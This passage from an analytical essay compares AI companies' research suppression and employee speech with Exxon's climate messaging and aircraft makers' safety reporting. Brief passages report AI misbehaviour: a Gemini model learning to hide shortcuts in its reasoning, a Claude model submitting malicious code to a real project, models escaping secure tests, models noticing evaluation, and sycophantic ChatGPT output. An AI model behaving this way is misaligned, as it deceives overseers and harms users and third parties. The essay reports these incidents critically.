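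Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone, and said they had corrected legal terms that the authors used inaccurately. That could explain some of the edits, since computer scientists may misjudge what counts as a "breach" or infringes copyright, but not why the authors had to remove the names of Google's products. Replacing "dangers" with "risks" would not mislead another expert much, but a reader who wants to know whether a particular product leaks personal data needs its name.

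At a staff meeting that month, Google's research executives promised changes. They said a new questionnaire would help identify risky projects and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean conceded that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing".

### DeepMind's embargoes

Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind in 2023. Carlini, who left DeepMind in March 2025, wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had kept publishing only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". His published papers may therefore have made DeepMind look more open than it was, because outsiders could not see the work of colleagues who were less stubborn or less secure in their jobs.

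The following month, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its controls on publishing research, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reported that one researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the paper on the transformer, the 2017 Google design on which most modern language models depend.

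Google has a fair commercial argument for keeping future breakthroughs like the transformer to itself, since publishing the transformer helped OpenAI become a rival. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others. Publishing a poor test score gives competitors no new technique. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind sometimes blocked papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing "hostile".

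DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. A six-month delay is short compared with those in the tobacco and drug cases, but in that time an AI company can replace the model a paper describes. A warning may therefore arrive after many people have stopped using the model.

Carlini moved to Anthropic. He understood that the company treated safety findings as research to publish and kept its model-building private for commercial reasons. He wrote this before starting the job and acknowledged that others might not get the assurances he had received.

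### OpenAI's policy and economics researchers

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave publishing constraints as one of several reasons. He wrote that reviewers examined the company's work from so many angles that he could not publish on all the topics he thought important. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publishing policy and still thought some limits were reasonable in industry, "but for me the constraints have become too much". He did not accuse the company of suppressing any particular result.

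When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, the company dispersed his AGI Readiness team and moved its economic research group under the new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left in September 2025. His farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. WIRED revealed the message that December. Its sources said at least one other member of the economic research team had also left and that OpenAI had become more guarded about negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace.

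OpenAI rejected that description and told WIRED that the team did rigorous analysis to help the public understand AI's effects on the economy, including possible disruption. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems, because it was putting the technology into the world.

Kwon's argument would justify publishing a proposed remedy alongside a bad forecast, but not withholding the forecast until a remedy existed. The company's structure also gives some reason for concern. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose job includes managing OpenAI's political reputation. The team had recently announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may well be true, but readers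 can't judge how representative it is without knowing what else the team found. Nobody has publicly identified a finished paper that OpenAI refused to release, so the evidence of suppression is weaker at OpenAI than at Google.

### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

Meta's critics describe control that begins well before anyone writes a paper, in research done mostly for product teams rather than journals.

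In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked internal research about teenagers' mental health. Six current and former employees alleged in September 2025 that, after the leak, Meta used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies. *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that internal documents show new rules for research on children, gender, race and harassment, including advice to avoid terms such as "illegal".

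In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that a lawyer decided which studies she could do on children's safety in virtual reality (VR). She said children in VR commonly encountered bullying and sexual approaches from adults. She could not give senators a percentage because Meta had not let her measure it.

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes Sattizahn's research on the safety of VR users in general, which he began leading in early 2022. In one study, 44% of users reported some harm in the past three weeks. Much of this was rudeness, which 39% reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Sattizahn said Meta told him to present the harms as common to the whole industry, and that it removed questions about emotional harm from later research because the answers were too "risky" to know. He also said Meta demanded that he erase evidence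 that children in Germany had received demands for sex acts and nude photographs.

Meta called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative" based on cherry-picked examples and said it stood by its researchers' work. A lawyer may have good reason to stop a psychologist from calling something illegal, and Google's lawyers may have had similar reasons over copyright. But a company that only wanted careful wording could edit the report and keep the survey question. The documents support the allegation about wording, but the claim that Meta destroyed evidence is harder for outsiders to check because successful destruction would leave little to examine.

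### Meta's study of people who stopped using Facebook

In 2020 Meta and the survey company Nielsen ran Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people deactivated Facebook. The study came to light in November 2025 through documents that Meta had to hand over in a lawsuit by American school districts, according to GigaLaw's *Lawsuit Filings Show Meta Stopped Research on Mental Health Links* (2025). People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Fast Company's summary of the filing. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result.

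Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". Participants knew they had left Facebook, so anyone who had heard it was bad for them might report feeling better for that reason alone. LegalReader quotes him as saying that Meta had designed a pilot to see whether it could solve this problem, and stopped because it couldn't.

Some staff disagreed. One researcher allegedly wrote, "The Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison", according to Carrier Management (2025). Another feared that if Meta stayed silent, it would be acting like the tobacco companies that kept what they knew about cigarettes to themselves. The school districts also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

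Stone's scientific objection is sound, but it applies to almost any experiment in which people knowingly give something up. Hunt Allcott and other economists published a similar study in 2020, in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported slightly better well-being. Meta could have published its own result with the same caveat. Because comparable evidence was already public, Meta's paper might have changed scientific opinion only a little, but lawmakers would have learned much more from it about what Meta knew.

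The halted study now features in a case in which four states seek penalties that could reach $1.4 trillion, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026). At a trial in Tennessee, a senior Meta data analyst defended keeping user research internal, saying he had seen during a famous leak how others could misinterpret and misrepresent it, Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reported. Journalists do sometimes treat a preliminary slide as a firm conclusion, but withholding the methods and full data makes that mistake harder to correct.

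More documents became public in October 2026. According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, they show Meta rejecting internal proposals to study teenagers' health while planning to turn academics against Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to mental illness. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, is more worried by what she describes as explicit plans to design biased studies. A company that chooses a study likely to produce a reassuring answer can publish it in full without having to suppress findings.

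### Embarrassing results that companies publish

AI companies also release findings that make their own work look bad. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The error taught the model to hide some of its shortcuts. It openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

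An outsider could hardly have discovered that mistake, so its publication is good evidence that Google's reviewers do not block everything embarrassing. Publication also gave other developers a useful warning. It did Google little harm, though, because the result supported the company's existing policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning.

Other companies' admissions followed events that were already public or soon would be. In May 2025 OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It admitted that it had released the update because user tests looked good, even though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users had already noticed the flattery but could not have known about the testers' doubts. In October 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of a test in which its Claude Mythos 5 model submitted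 malicious code to a real software project, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic could not have kept the incident quiet, because the UK AI Security Institute had run the test and published its own account.

Companies can also publish safety information late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. It told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A later article in Fortune (2025) noted that a six-page card appeared three weeks after the release, although Google had promised at an international summit to report its models' capabilities and risks publicly. OpenAI's card for Deep Research was also weeks late, so people were using both products before they could read the safety information.

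### Counting papers on AI risks

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from an AI model, the researchers classified 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability. They divided credit for joint papers, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper.

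By this measure, 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety. The companies concentrated on testing models and training them to behave as intended, and did less research on what happens once people use them. Strauss and colleagues measured that gap by searching titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and known problems.

| Topic | Company papers (share of 1,527) | University papers (share of 3,578) |
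|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Influence on behaviour, such as persuasion or flattery | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| All the risk areas searched | 67 (4%) | 217 (6%) |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole difference between 4% and 6%. Each group devoted a little over 3% of its papers to the remaining areas. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. University researchers don't need a company's approval for most of their work, so company vetoes can't be the only reason for the neglect. Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with extreme future risks and outsiders' lack of access to data on how people use the products.

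The search would miss a relevant paper whose title and abstract lacked the chosen words. The researchers also excluded system cards, the reports that accompany new models, in which companies disclose many of their safety results. The count therefore measures attention in research papers better than total disclosure.

The study by Strauss and colleagues cannot measure suppression because it includes only published work. A company that never studied addiction would look the same in its data as one that studied it and withheld the results. The study did find a steep fall in DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, which fits later reports of tighter review but also fits DeepMind's shift from research to building products.

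### Competition, misuse and reputation

A company may withhold a finding because it would help competitors, help attackers or make the company look bad. Concerns about competition and misuse can justify some secrecy, but protecting the company's reputation gives the public no comparable benefit. A single paper can raise all three concerns. For example, if DeepMind blocks a paper on a flaw in a rival's model, it may be protecting that model's users, avoiding a quarrel with the rival or discouraging the rival from publishing flaws in Gemini.

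Uncertainty about why a company withheld its research can last for years, as it did with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version, citing the risk of misuse, and released it that November. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt. Six years later OpenAI was still arguing with Brundage, its former policy lead, who accused it of rewriting the history of the launch (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

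A company's edits to a paper can be better evidence of its motives than the reason it gives. Google let Carlini and his co-authors publish the attack method in their paper on extracting training data, but its lawyers toned down the language and removed references to Google technology. A reviewer worried mainly about misuse would have cut the method and had little reason to make those changes. They make more sense as an attempt to limit legal liability or protect Google's reputation.

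Delays are harder to interpret. An embargo can protect a commercial lead or give engineers time to fix a vulnerability, but it can also make a bad result less embarrassing, because by the time the paper appears the company can say it has replaced the model.

Companies could reduce this uncertainty by reporting each year how many papers their reviewers refused, delayed or substantially changed, and why. The totals would reveal no secrets. Since a reviewer could label an embarrassing result "commercially sensitive", someone independent would need to read a sample of the refused papers in confidence.

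## Who may comment in public: oil company scientists and AI staff

Scientists who are free to publish may still be unable to correct what their employer tells the public. Exxon is the best-documented case. From the late 1970s, its scientists told managers that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and they published much of their work in journals. Mobil bought newspaper advertisements that stressed doubt, as did ExxonMobil after the two companies merged in 1999.

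### What Exxon's scientists told managers and other scientists

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. One of his graphs, taken from an outside climate scientist, showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon then ran three large research projects from about 1979 to 1982. Ed Garvey, who helped measure carbon dioxide in the ocean and air, said the company had not tried to steer his team, according to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*.

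The company's modellers also tested a proposal by Reginald Newell, a professor at MIT, that evaporation near the equator might greatly reduce global warming. Confirming it would have been good news for an oil company. Cohen (1982), the director of one of Exxon's laboratories, reported in a letter to headquarters that evaporation did limit warming near the equator, but that extra warming at the poles made up for it. The global average stayed within the scientific consensus of 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming for a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

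Cohen enclosed a timetable for presenting the work at two scientific meetings and submitting two papers. A note to the timetable made the first paper conditional on "formal publication clearance", so Exxon had some form of publication review. According to TheBlaze (2015), Cohen expected the results to attract media attention because of Exxon's main business, but argued that the company had an "ethical responsibility" to permit publication.

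Exxon limited its climate science more by cutting budgets than by blocking papers. During the 1980s it cut its annual spending on this research by well over half, and its scientists then published no peer-reviewed climate papers for five years, according to SEJ's *Exxon Made Deep Cuts in Climate Research Budget in the 1980s*.

The company's forecasts were good. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared 16 temperature projections with the warming that followed, in most cases up to 2019. The projections came from seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers dated 1977 to 2003. Company scientists, usually working with academics, had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections.

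Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched the observed warming within statistical error. Twelve (75%) did so once the researchers allowed for differences between the expected and actual rise in greenhouse gases. When they counted each graph or table once, instead of each emissions scenario, the result was 10 of 12 (83%). Projections with wide error ranges pass this test more easily, so the averages also matter. On average, the company's scientists predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, and independent scientists predicted 0.19°C.

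Exxon knew about as much as university and government scientists did. ExxonMobil says its understanding developed along with that of the wider scientific community. On either account, it is hard to see the science as a secret the company kept from other experts.

### What the advertisements told newspaper readers

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, including advertisements that ran as paid columns on the opinion page of the *New York Times*. They recorded whether each document supported or cast doubt on the claims that global warming was real and human-caused, that it was serious, and that it could be solved. Many documents took no position on one or more of these claims.

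| Type of document | Accepted that warming is real and human-caused | Doubted that it is serious | Doubted that it can be solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers (72) | 39 of 47 (83%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 72 (3%) |
| Other publications (47) | 23 of 35 (66%) | 9 of 22 (41%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Internal documents (32) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 of 17 (18%) | 3 of 32 (9%) |
| Advertisements (36) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 13 of 21 (62%) | 23 of 36 (64%) |

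The first two columns of figures count only documents that took a position. Of the 26 advertisements that took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, 21 (81%) expressed doubt and two were mixed. In one 1997 advertisement, Mobil said the "science of climate change is too uncertain" to justify a plan that could harm economies. Two years earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, had found a discernible human influence on the climate.

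The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on which doubts the researchers chose to excuse. They excused doubts that warming was happening in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubts that humans were causing it in documents from 1995 or earlier, because the IPCC had not yet settled those points. Without that allowance, three of the 18 internal documents (17%) accepted human-caused warming without expressing doubt, 11 combined acceptance with doubt, and four expressed only doubt.

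The allowance is reasonable, because a scientist in 1982 could expect warming and still say truthfully that nobody had detected it yet. But it means managers read a more qualified message than the headline figure suggests. The advertisements kept the doubts and left out most of the rest. Many of them ran after the IPCC had answered those doubts, including nine that expressed doubt in 1997 alone.

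### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil's statement called Supran and Oreskes's study "inaccurate and preposterous" and described them as activists. The company also said they had admitted they were wrong to claim that it hid its research. In the Los Angeles Times' *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017), Supran and Oreskes replied that they had never made that claim. Their study concluded that ExxonMobil had contributed to climate science and had not suppressed it.

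Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, made more specific criticisms in the journal that had published the study. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, he said the researchers had examined only a tiny share of Mobil's advertisements, that the campaign group Greenpeace had chosen them, and that the study blamed Exxon for Mobil's statements.

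In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), Supran and Oreskes answered that most of the other advertisements were irrelevant because at most 4% took any position on human-caused warming. Greenpeace could still have picked the worst of the relevant ones.

In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched a larger set of 1,448 advertisements and found 13 more from 1989–2004 that took a position. Only about half of these expressed doubt, so adding them lowered the share expressing doubt in that period from 81% to 72%. This suggests that the original collection somewhat overrepresented doubt, but not by enough to change the conclusion. The share for all years from 1972 to 2009 was 51%. After 2004 the advertisements increasingly discussed the "risk" of climate change and ways to reduce emissions.

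Swarup's point about the two companies has some merit. In the study, the internal documents and papers from before the 1999 merger came mostly from Exxon and the advertisements came from Mobil, so the contrast between them partly reflects a difference between the firms. Supran and Oreskes replied that Mobil knew the science too. In a 1983 report, Mobil noted that doubling carbon dioxide might warm the Earth by 1.7 to 3.3°C and that public concern might lead to limits on fossil fuels. The advertisements from 2000 onward are still better evidence of a company contradicting its own scientists, because by then the same company employed the scientists and placed the advertisements.

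ExxonMobil also paid Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on this method of analysing texts, to review the study. She concluded that the study "lacks reliability, validity, objectivity", according to The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign*. No peer-reviewed journal has published her review. Supran and Oreskes separately classified 36 of the documents and agreed on the overall position on human-caused warming in 89% of them. Supran (2024) told a US Senate committee that ExxonMobil had never disputed their classification of any particular statement.

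Neither researcher was neutral, however. Both had criticised the company, and Oreskes had done 3.5 hours of paid consulting in 2017 for a law firm suing oil companies. The classification would have been more convincing if people with no stake in the dispute had done it, though newspaper readers can largely judge an advertisement headed "Unsettled Science" for themselves.

### Why the papers did not correct the advertisements

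Scientists and newspaper readers saw different material. Half of the company's 72 peer-reviewed papers had 21 citations or fewer, and Supran and Oreskes estimated that a typical paper had tens to hundreds of readers. The company's newspaper advertisements had readerships in the millions and cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars.

Exxon planned its communications for separate audiences. Its research gave it standing with scientists and government officials, while a 1980 communications plan targeted "opinion leaders who are not scientists". By 1988–89 the plan was to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. A journalist or politician could have noticed the contradiction between Exxon's advertisements and its research papers, but many of the papers were hard to get without a university library and hard to understand without training.

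Few of the company's own scientists were in a position to point out the contradiction. Haroon Kheshgi, who joined Exxon in 1986, co-wrote 52 of the 72 papers and contributed to the 1995 IPCC report that found a human influence on the climate. Five years later, ExxonMobil advertised that scientists could not attribute recent warming to human causes. Kheshgi, its main climate scientist, could not have corrected this in public without contradicting his employer.

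Supran and Oreskes report no written rule forbidding Exxon's scientists from responding publicly to its advertisements. The company may not have needed one, because executives and public affairs staff were responsible for explaining its position to the public, and a scientist who publicly disagreed would have taken a personal risk with little chance of changing the next advertisement. Garvey, who had left when Exxon ended his project, noticed the advertisements over the years and was "very disappointed because I knew the quality of the science".

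One outsider who objected was Lloyd Keigwin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, whose graph of past sea temperatures appeared in ExxonMobil's "Unsettled Science" advertisement. He called the company's use of the data "very misleading". Keigwin could explain what the graph showed, but not what ExxonMobil's scientists had told its executives.

An expert who can speak in public may draw wide attention to a risk. In 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told Congress that he was 99% confident that human-caused warming had begun, and the subject became front-page news. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared Hansen's temperature projections with Exxon's using a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that nothing will change. Hansen's projections scored between 38% and 66%, and those from Exxon's own models averaged 72%. Exxon's scientists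 had forecasts at least as good as Hansen's, but nobody presented them to the public with the same urgency.

Exxon's scientists were free to publish, so other scientists could use their results. But the papers alone could not show voters that the company's own experts disagreed with its advertisements, so most people could not tell whether to trust its public statements. A public correction from an Exxon scientist would have revealed the disagreement, even though it would have added little to climate science.

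### Speaking for oneself at AI companies

AI companies also distinguish between what staff say for themselves and what they say for their employer. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that employees may take part in politics "in their personal capacities", including by giving money or advice to candidates and campaigns. When they do, "they speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

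The statement covers political activity, not comment on OpenAI's work. It doesn't specify when staff may speak to a reporter, sign an open letter or testify about a model, or whether they need permission. Political donors can quote its public assurance if a manager objects, but it offers no comparable assurance to an engineer who wants to tell a journalist about a safety test. The engineer would also have to consider the confidentiality agreement.

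Several current Anthropic employees have used a similar distinction. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote publicly in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and said that he was writing in a personal capacity. His statement shows that a senior researcher felt able to seriously criticise the whole industry while still employed. It doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a junior employee, or anyone who criticised a particular product. Current Google DeepMind staff bound by its lifetime clause have more reason for caution.

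A company can reasonably object if an engineer appears to announce its policy, and engineers can avoid this by saying that they speak in a personal capacity. But readers care about such statements largely because of the speaker's job, so the disclaimer separates the statement from the job less than it seems to. A rule that bans staff from claiming to speak for the company would meet that objection and still let them comment.

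### Letters and donations

By 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the number of signatories later passed 1,300, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

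Signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is safer than speaking alone, because a company would find it hard to punish that many of its own researchers. The 13 people who signed the Right to Warn letter had much less of this protection. A large letter also shows outsiders how many insiders will publicly support a request. But it doesn't show what each of them has seen at work. Some signatories may have read alarming test results, while others may have relied on news reports or on colleagues they trust.

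Some OpenAI staff have also spent money opposing a political network that their company's president supports. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that supports candidates who favour stricter safety rules for AI companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million to a rival network, Leading the Future. The network says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

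One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of the money that came from employees. His donations totaled at least $428,000, including gifts to three candidates and another political committee. He said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. At a meeting in May, staff also questioned Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, about the company's relationship with Leading the Future.

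Donations are unusually easy to check, because American election filings list the donor's name, employer and amount. Because donations cost money, the donors are also less likely to be merely repeating a fashionable opinion. The filings show that some safety researchers want stronger rules, but they contain nothing about how a model behaves, so outsiders have to guess how far the researchers' views come from confidential knowledge.

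Sneha Revanur, the head of the AI policy group Encode, saw the seven employees' donations to Guardrails Alliance as a sign that OpenAI staff felt able to oppose their leaders. That inference is fair for politics, where OpenAI has publicly promised this freedom. But being equally free to donate does not give staff equal influence, because the Brockmans' $25 million was about 116 times what the seven employees had given.

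### The resignations of Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that the "world is in peril". According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026), he said that the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", and mentioned bioterrorism among other risks. The remark about pressure could be important because it concerns Anthropic itself. But without an example of a decision that the pressure changed, outsiders can't tell whether he was describing a serious failure or an ordinary disagreement over priorities.

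Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He passed up a large reward, though unlike Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, he was not giving up shares he had already earned. Leaving when he did is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that his predictions are correct.

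Coxon also narrowed the accusation in the interview with Axios. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Someone who read only the posts, which had more than 115 million views, could easily have thought he was reporting misconduct he had witnessed.

Two current employees supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

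These statements contained some claims that outsiders could check, along with judgements that they could not.

| Claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Models know when people are testing them (Coxon) | By testing the models and reading their written reasoning, where the company allows it |
| Models from several developers have broken out of secure tests and into real companies (Marks) | From the companies' own announcements |
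| Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | Anthropic could disprove this by publishing a plan |
| Senior staff are more concerned than junior staff (Marks) | With an anonymous survey of employees |
| The safety team constantly faces pressure to set aside what matters most (Sharma) | Only with examples or internal records |
| AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade (Hubinger) | No direct check, since this is a personal estimate |

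The most concrete claim, that models had broken out of tests, was not new. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced the incidents that summer, about a week apart. Coxon's claim about testing was more useful because he called it "just a daily fact" of working with the models. It gives outside evaluators a specific reason to doubt that a model will behave after release as it did in their tests.

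Hubinger's remark about the missing plan may be the most informative, because the person who leads the company's alignment science would be expected to know of any plan, while most employees might not. The remark also disclosed no technical secret.

None of the claims in the table came with a test result, an internal document or the date of a disputed decision. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of these omissions, but Coxon's comments to Axios suggest that he was mainly concerned about the future. Exxon's scientists, by contrast, published detailed figures but did not publicly say what those figures implied about the company's advertisements.

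### When executives give the warning themselves

Unlike the oil executives, AI executives publicly say their industry's product could be extremely dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in early 2026 that AI progress was too fast, and called for regulation to make companies slow down. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned about racing to build AI that improves itself and favoured binding rules. By contrast, Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation".

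These warnings make it hard to accuse AI companies of hiding the general danger. They also mean that readers learn less when an employee expresses alarm, since an Anthropic researcher who says that AI could cause a catastrophe largely agrees with the chief executive. An Exxon scientist who publicly accepted human-caused warming in 2000 would have contradicted the company, and readers would have learned something about Exxon.

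The employee's statement can still help people judge whether the executives mean their warnings of extinction, which sceptics suspect are a way to advertise how powerful the products are. Coxon wrote that "This is not a marketing stunt" and said he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But he still held equity in OpenAI, which might benefit from excitement about AI in general. The number of employees who signed the July letter is therefore better evidence on this point than any one resignation, though many signatories presumably own equity too.

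Outsiders learn little about a company's own conduct from an executive's general warning. They still don't know which safeguards failed recently, whether managers overruled a safety team or how a new model performed in tests. The warning can even make the company look more open than it is, because people who hear a frank statement about the future may not notice that it contains no information about current products.

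The executives' more specific reassurances are closer to Exxon's advertisements. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though they say the consequences can be worse when those models fail to. Outsiders can check part of this on released models, but only the companies and evaluators they give access can check it on models still in development. If a researcher's tests on an unreleased model showed the opposite, the researcher would have to disclose the results to correct the executives, since another statement that AI might end humanity would not address their claim.

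## Internal reporting channels at aircraft makers and AI companies

Employees barred from warning the public about a hazard can usually still report it to their employer. An internal report may be the quickest way to get the hazard fixed, because it goes to people who understand the product and can change it. It also avoids revealing secrets to outsiders. But it can leave knowledge of the hazard with the managers whose decisions caused the concern. The report's effect depends largely on who receives it, who can overrule them, and whether a regulator sees it. The evidence from aircraft makers is unusually good because, after crashes, investigators and courts reconstructed what engineers had told their managers.

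### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open over Windsor, Ontario. The loss of pressure in the hold made part of the cabin floor collapse and damaged the controls, but the crew landed safely. Two weeks later, Dan Applegate, director of product engineering at Convair, which built the DC-10's fuselage for McDonnell Douglas, wrote a memo to his managers. He thought more doors would inevitably open over the next twenty years, and expected this to "usually result in the loss of the airplane".

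J. B. Hurt, who managed Convair's work on the DC-10, did not dispute the facts in the memo. He saw "an interesting legal and moral problem", because Convair might have to pay for the repairs if it raised the matter with McDonnell Douglas. Convair's management decided not to raise it. According to Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page in *Destination Disaster* (1976), Convair's contract also barred it from taking such concerns directly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. On 3 March 1974, the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened shortly after take-off from Paris, and the crash killed all 346 people on board. The memo became public through the lawsuits that followed.

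Sending the memo to the FAA might not have prevented the crash. The agency already knew about the Windsor accident and had accepted an informal agreement with McDonnell Douglas instead of ordering airlines to modify the doors. The manufacturer's records also wrongly showed that the Turkish Airlines plane had received a modification. But the FAA would have found its informal agreement much harder to defend if the company that built the fuselage had sent it a written forecast of fatal crashes.

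### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has selected and managed these employees, known as authorised representatives. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 people in the company's programme. Delegation is practical because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. But a representative who finds a problem may have to report it against the wishes of the company that sets their pay.

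Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020 describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA.

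In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about pressure from managers. Of those who answered, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing deserves some credit for asking, but the committee got the survey from a whistleblower, after both crashes. The results suggest that Boeing managers had little reason to be reassured if they received few complaints, though they don't show that pressure changed any particular safety decision.

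### Warnings that stopped inside Boeing

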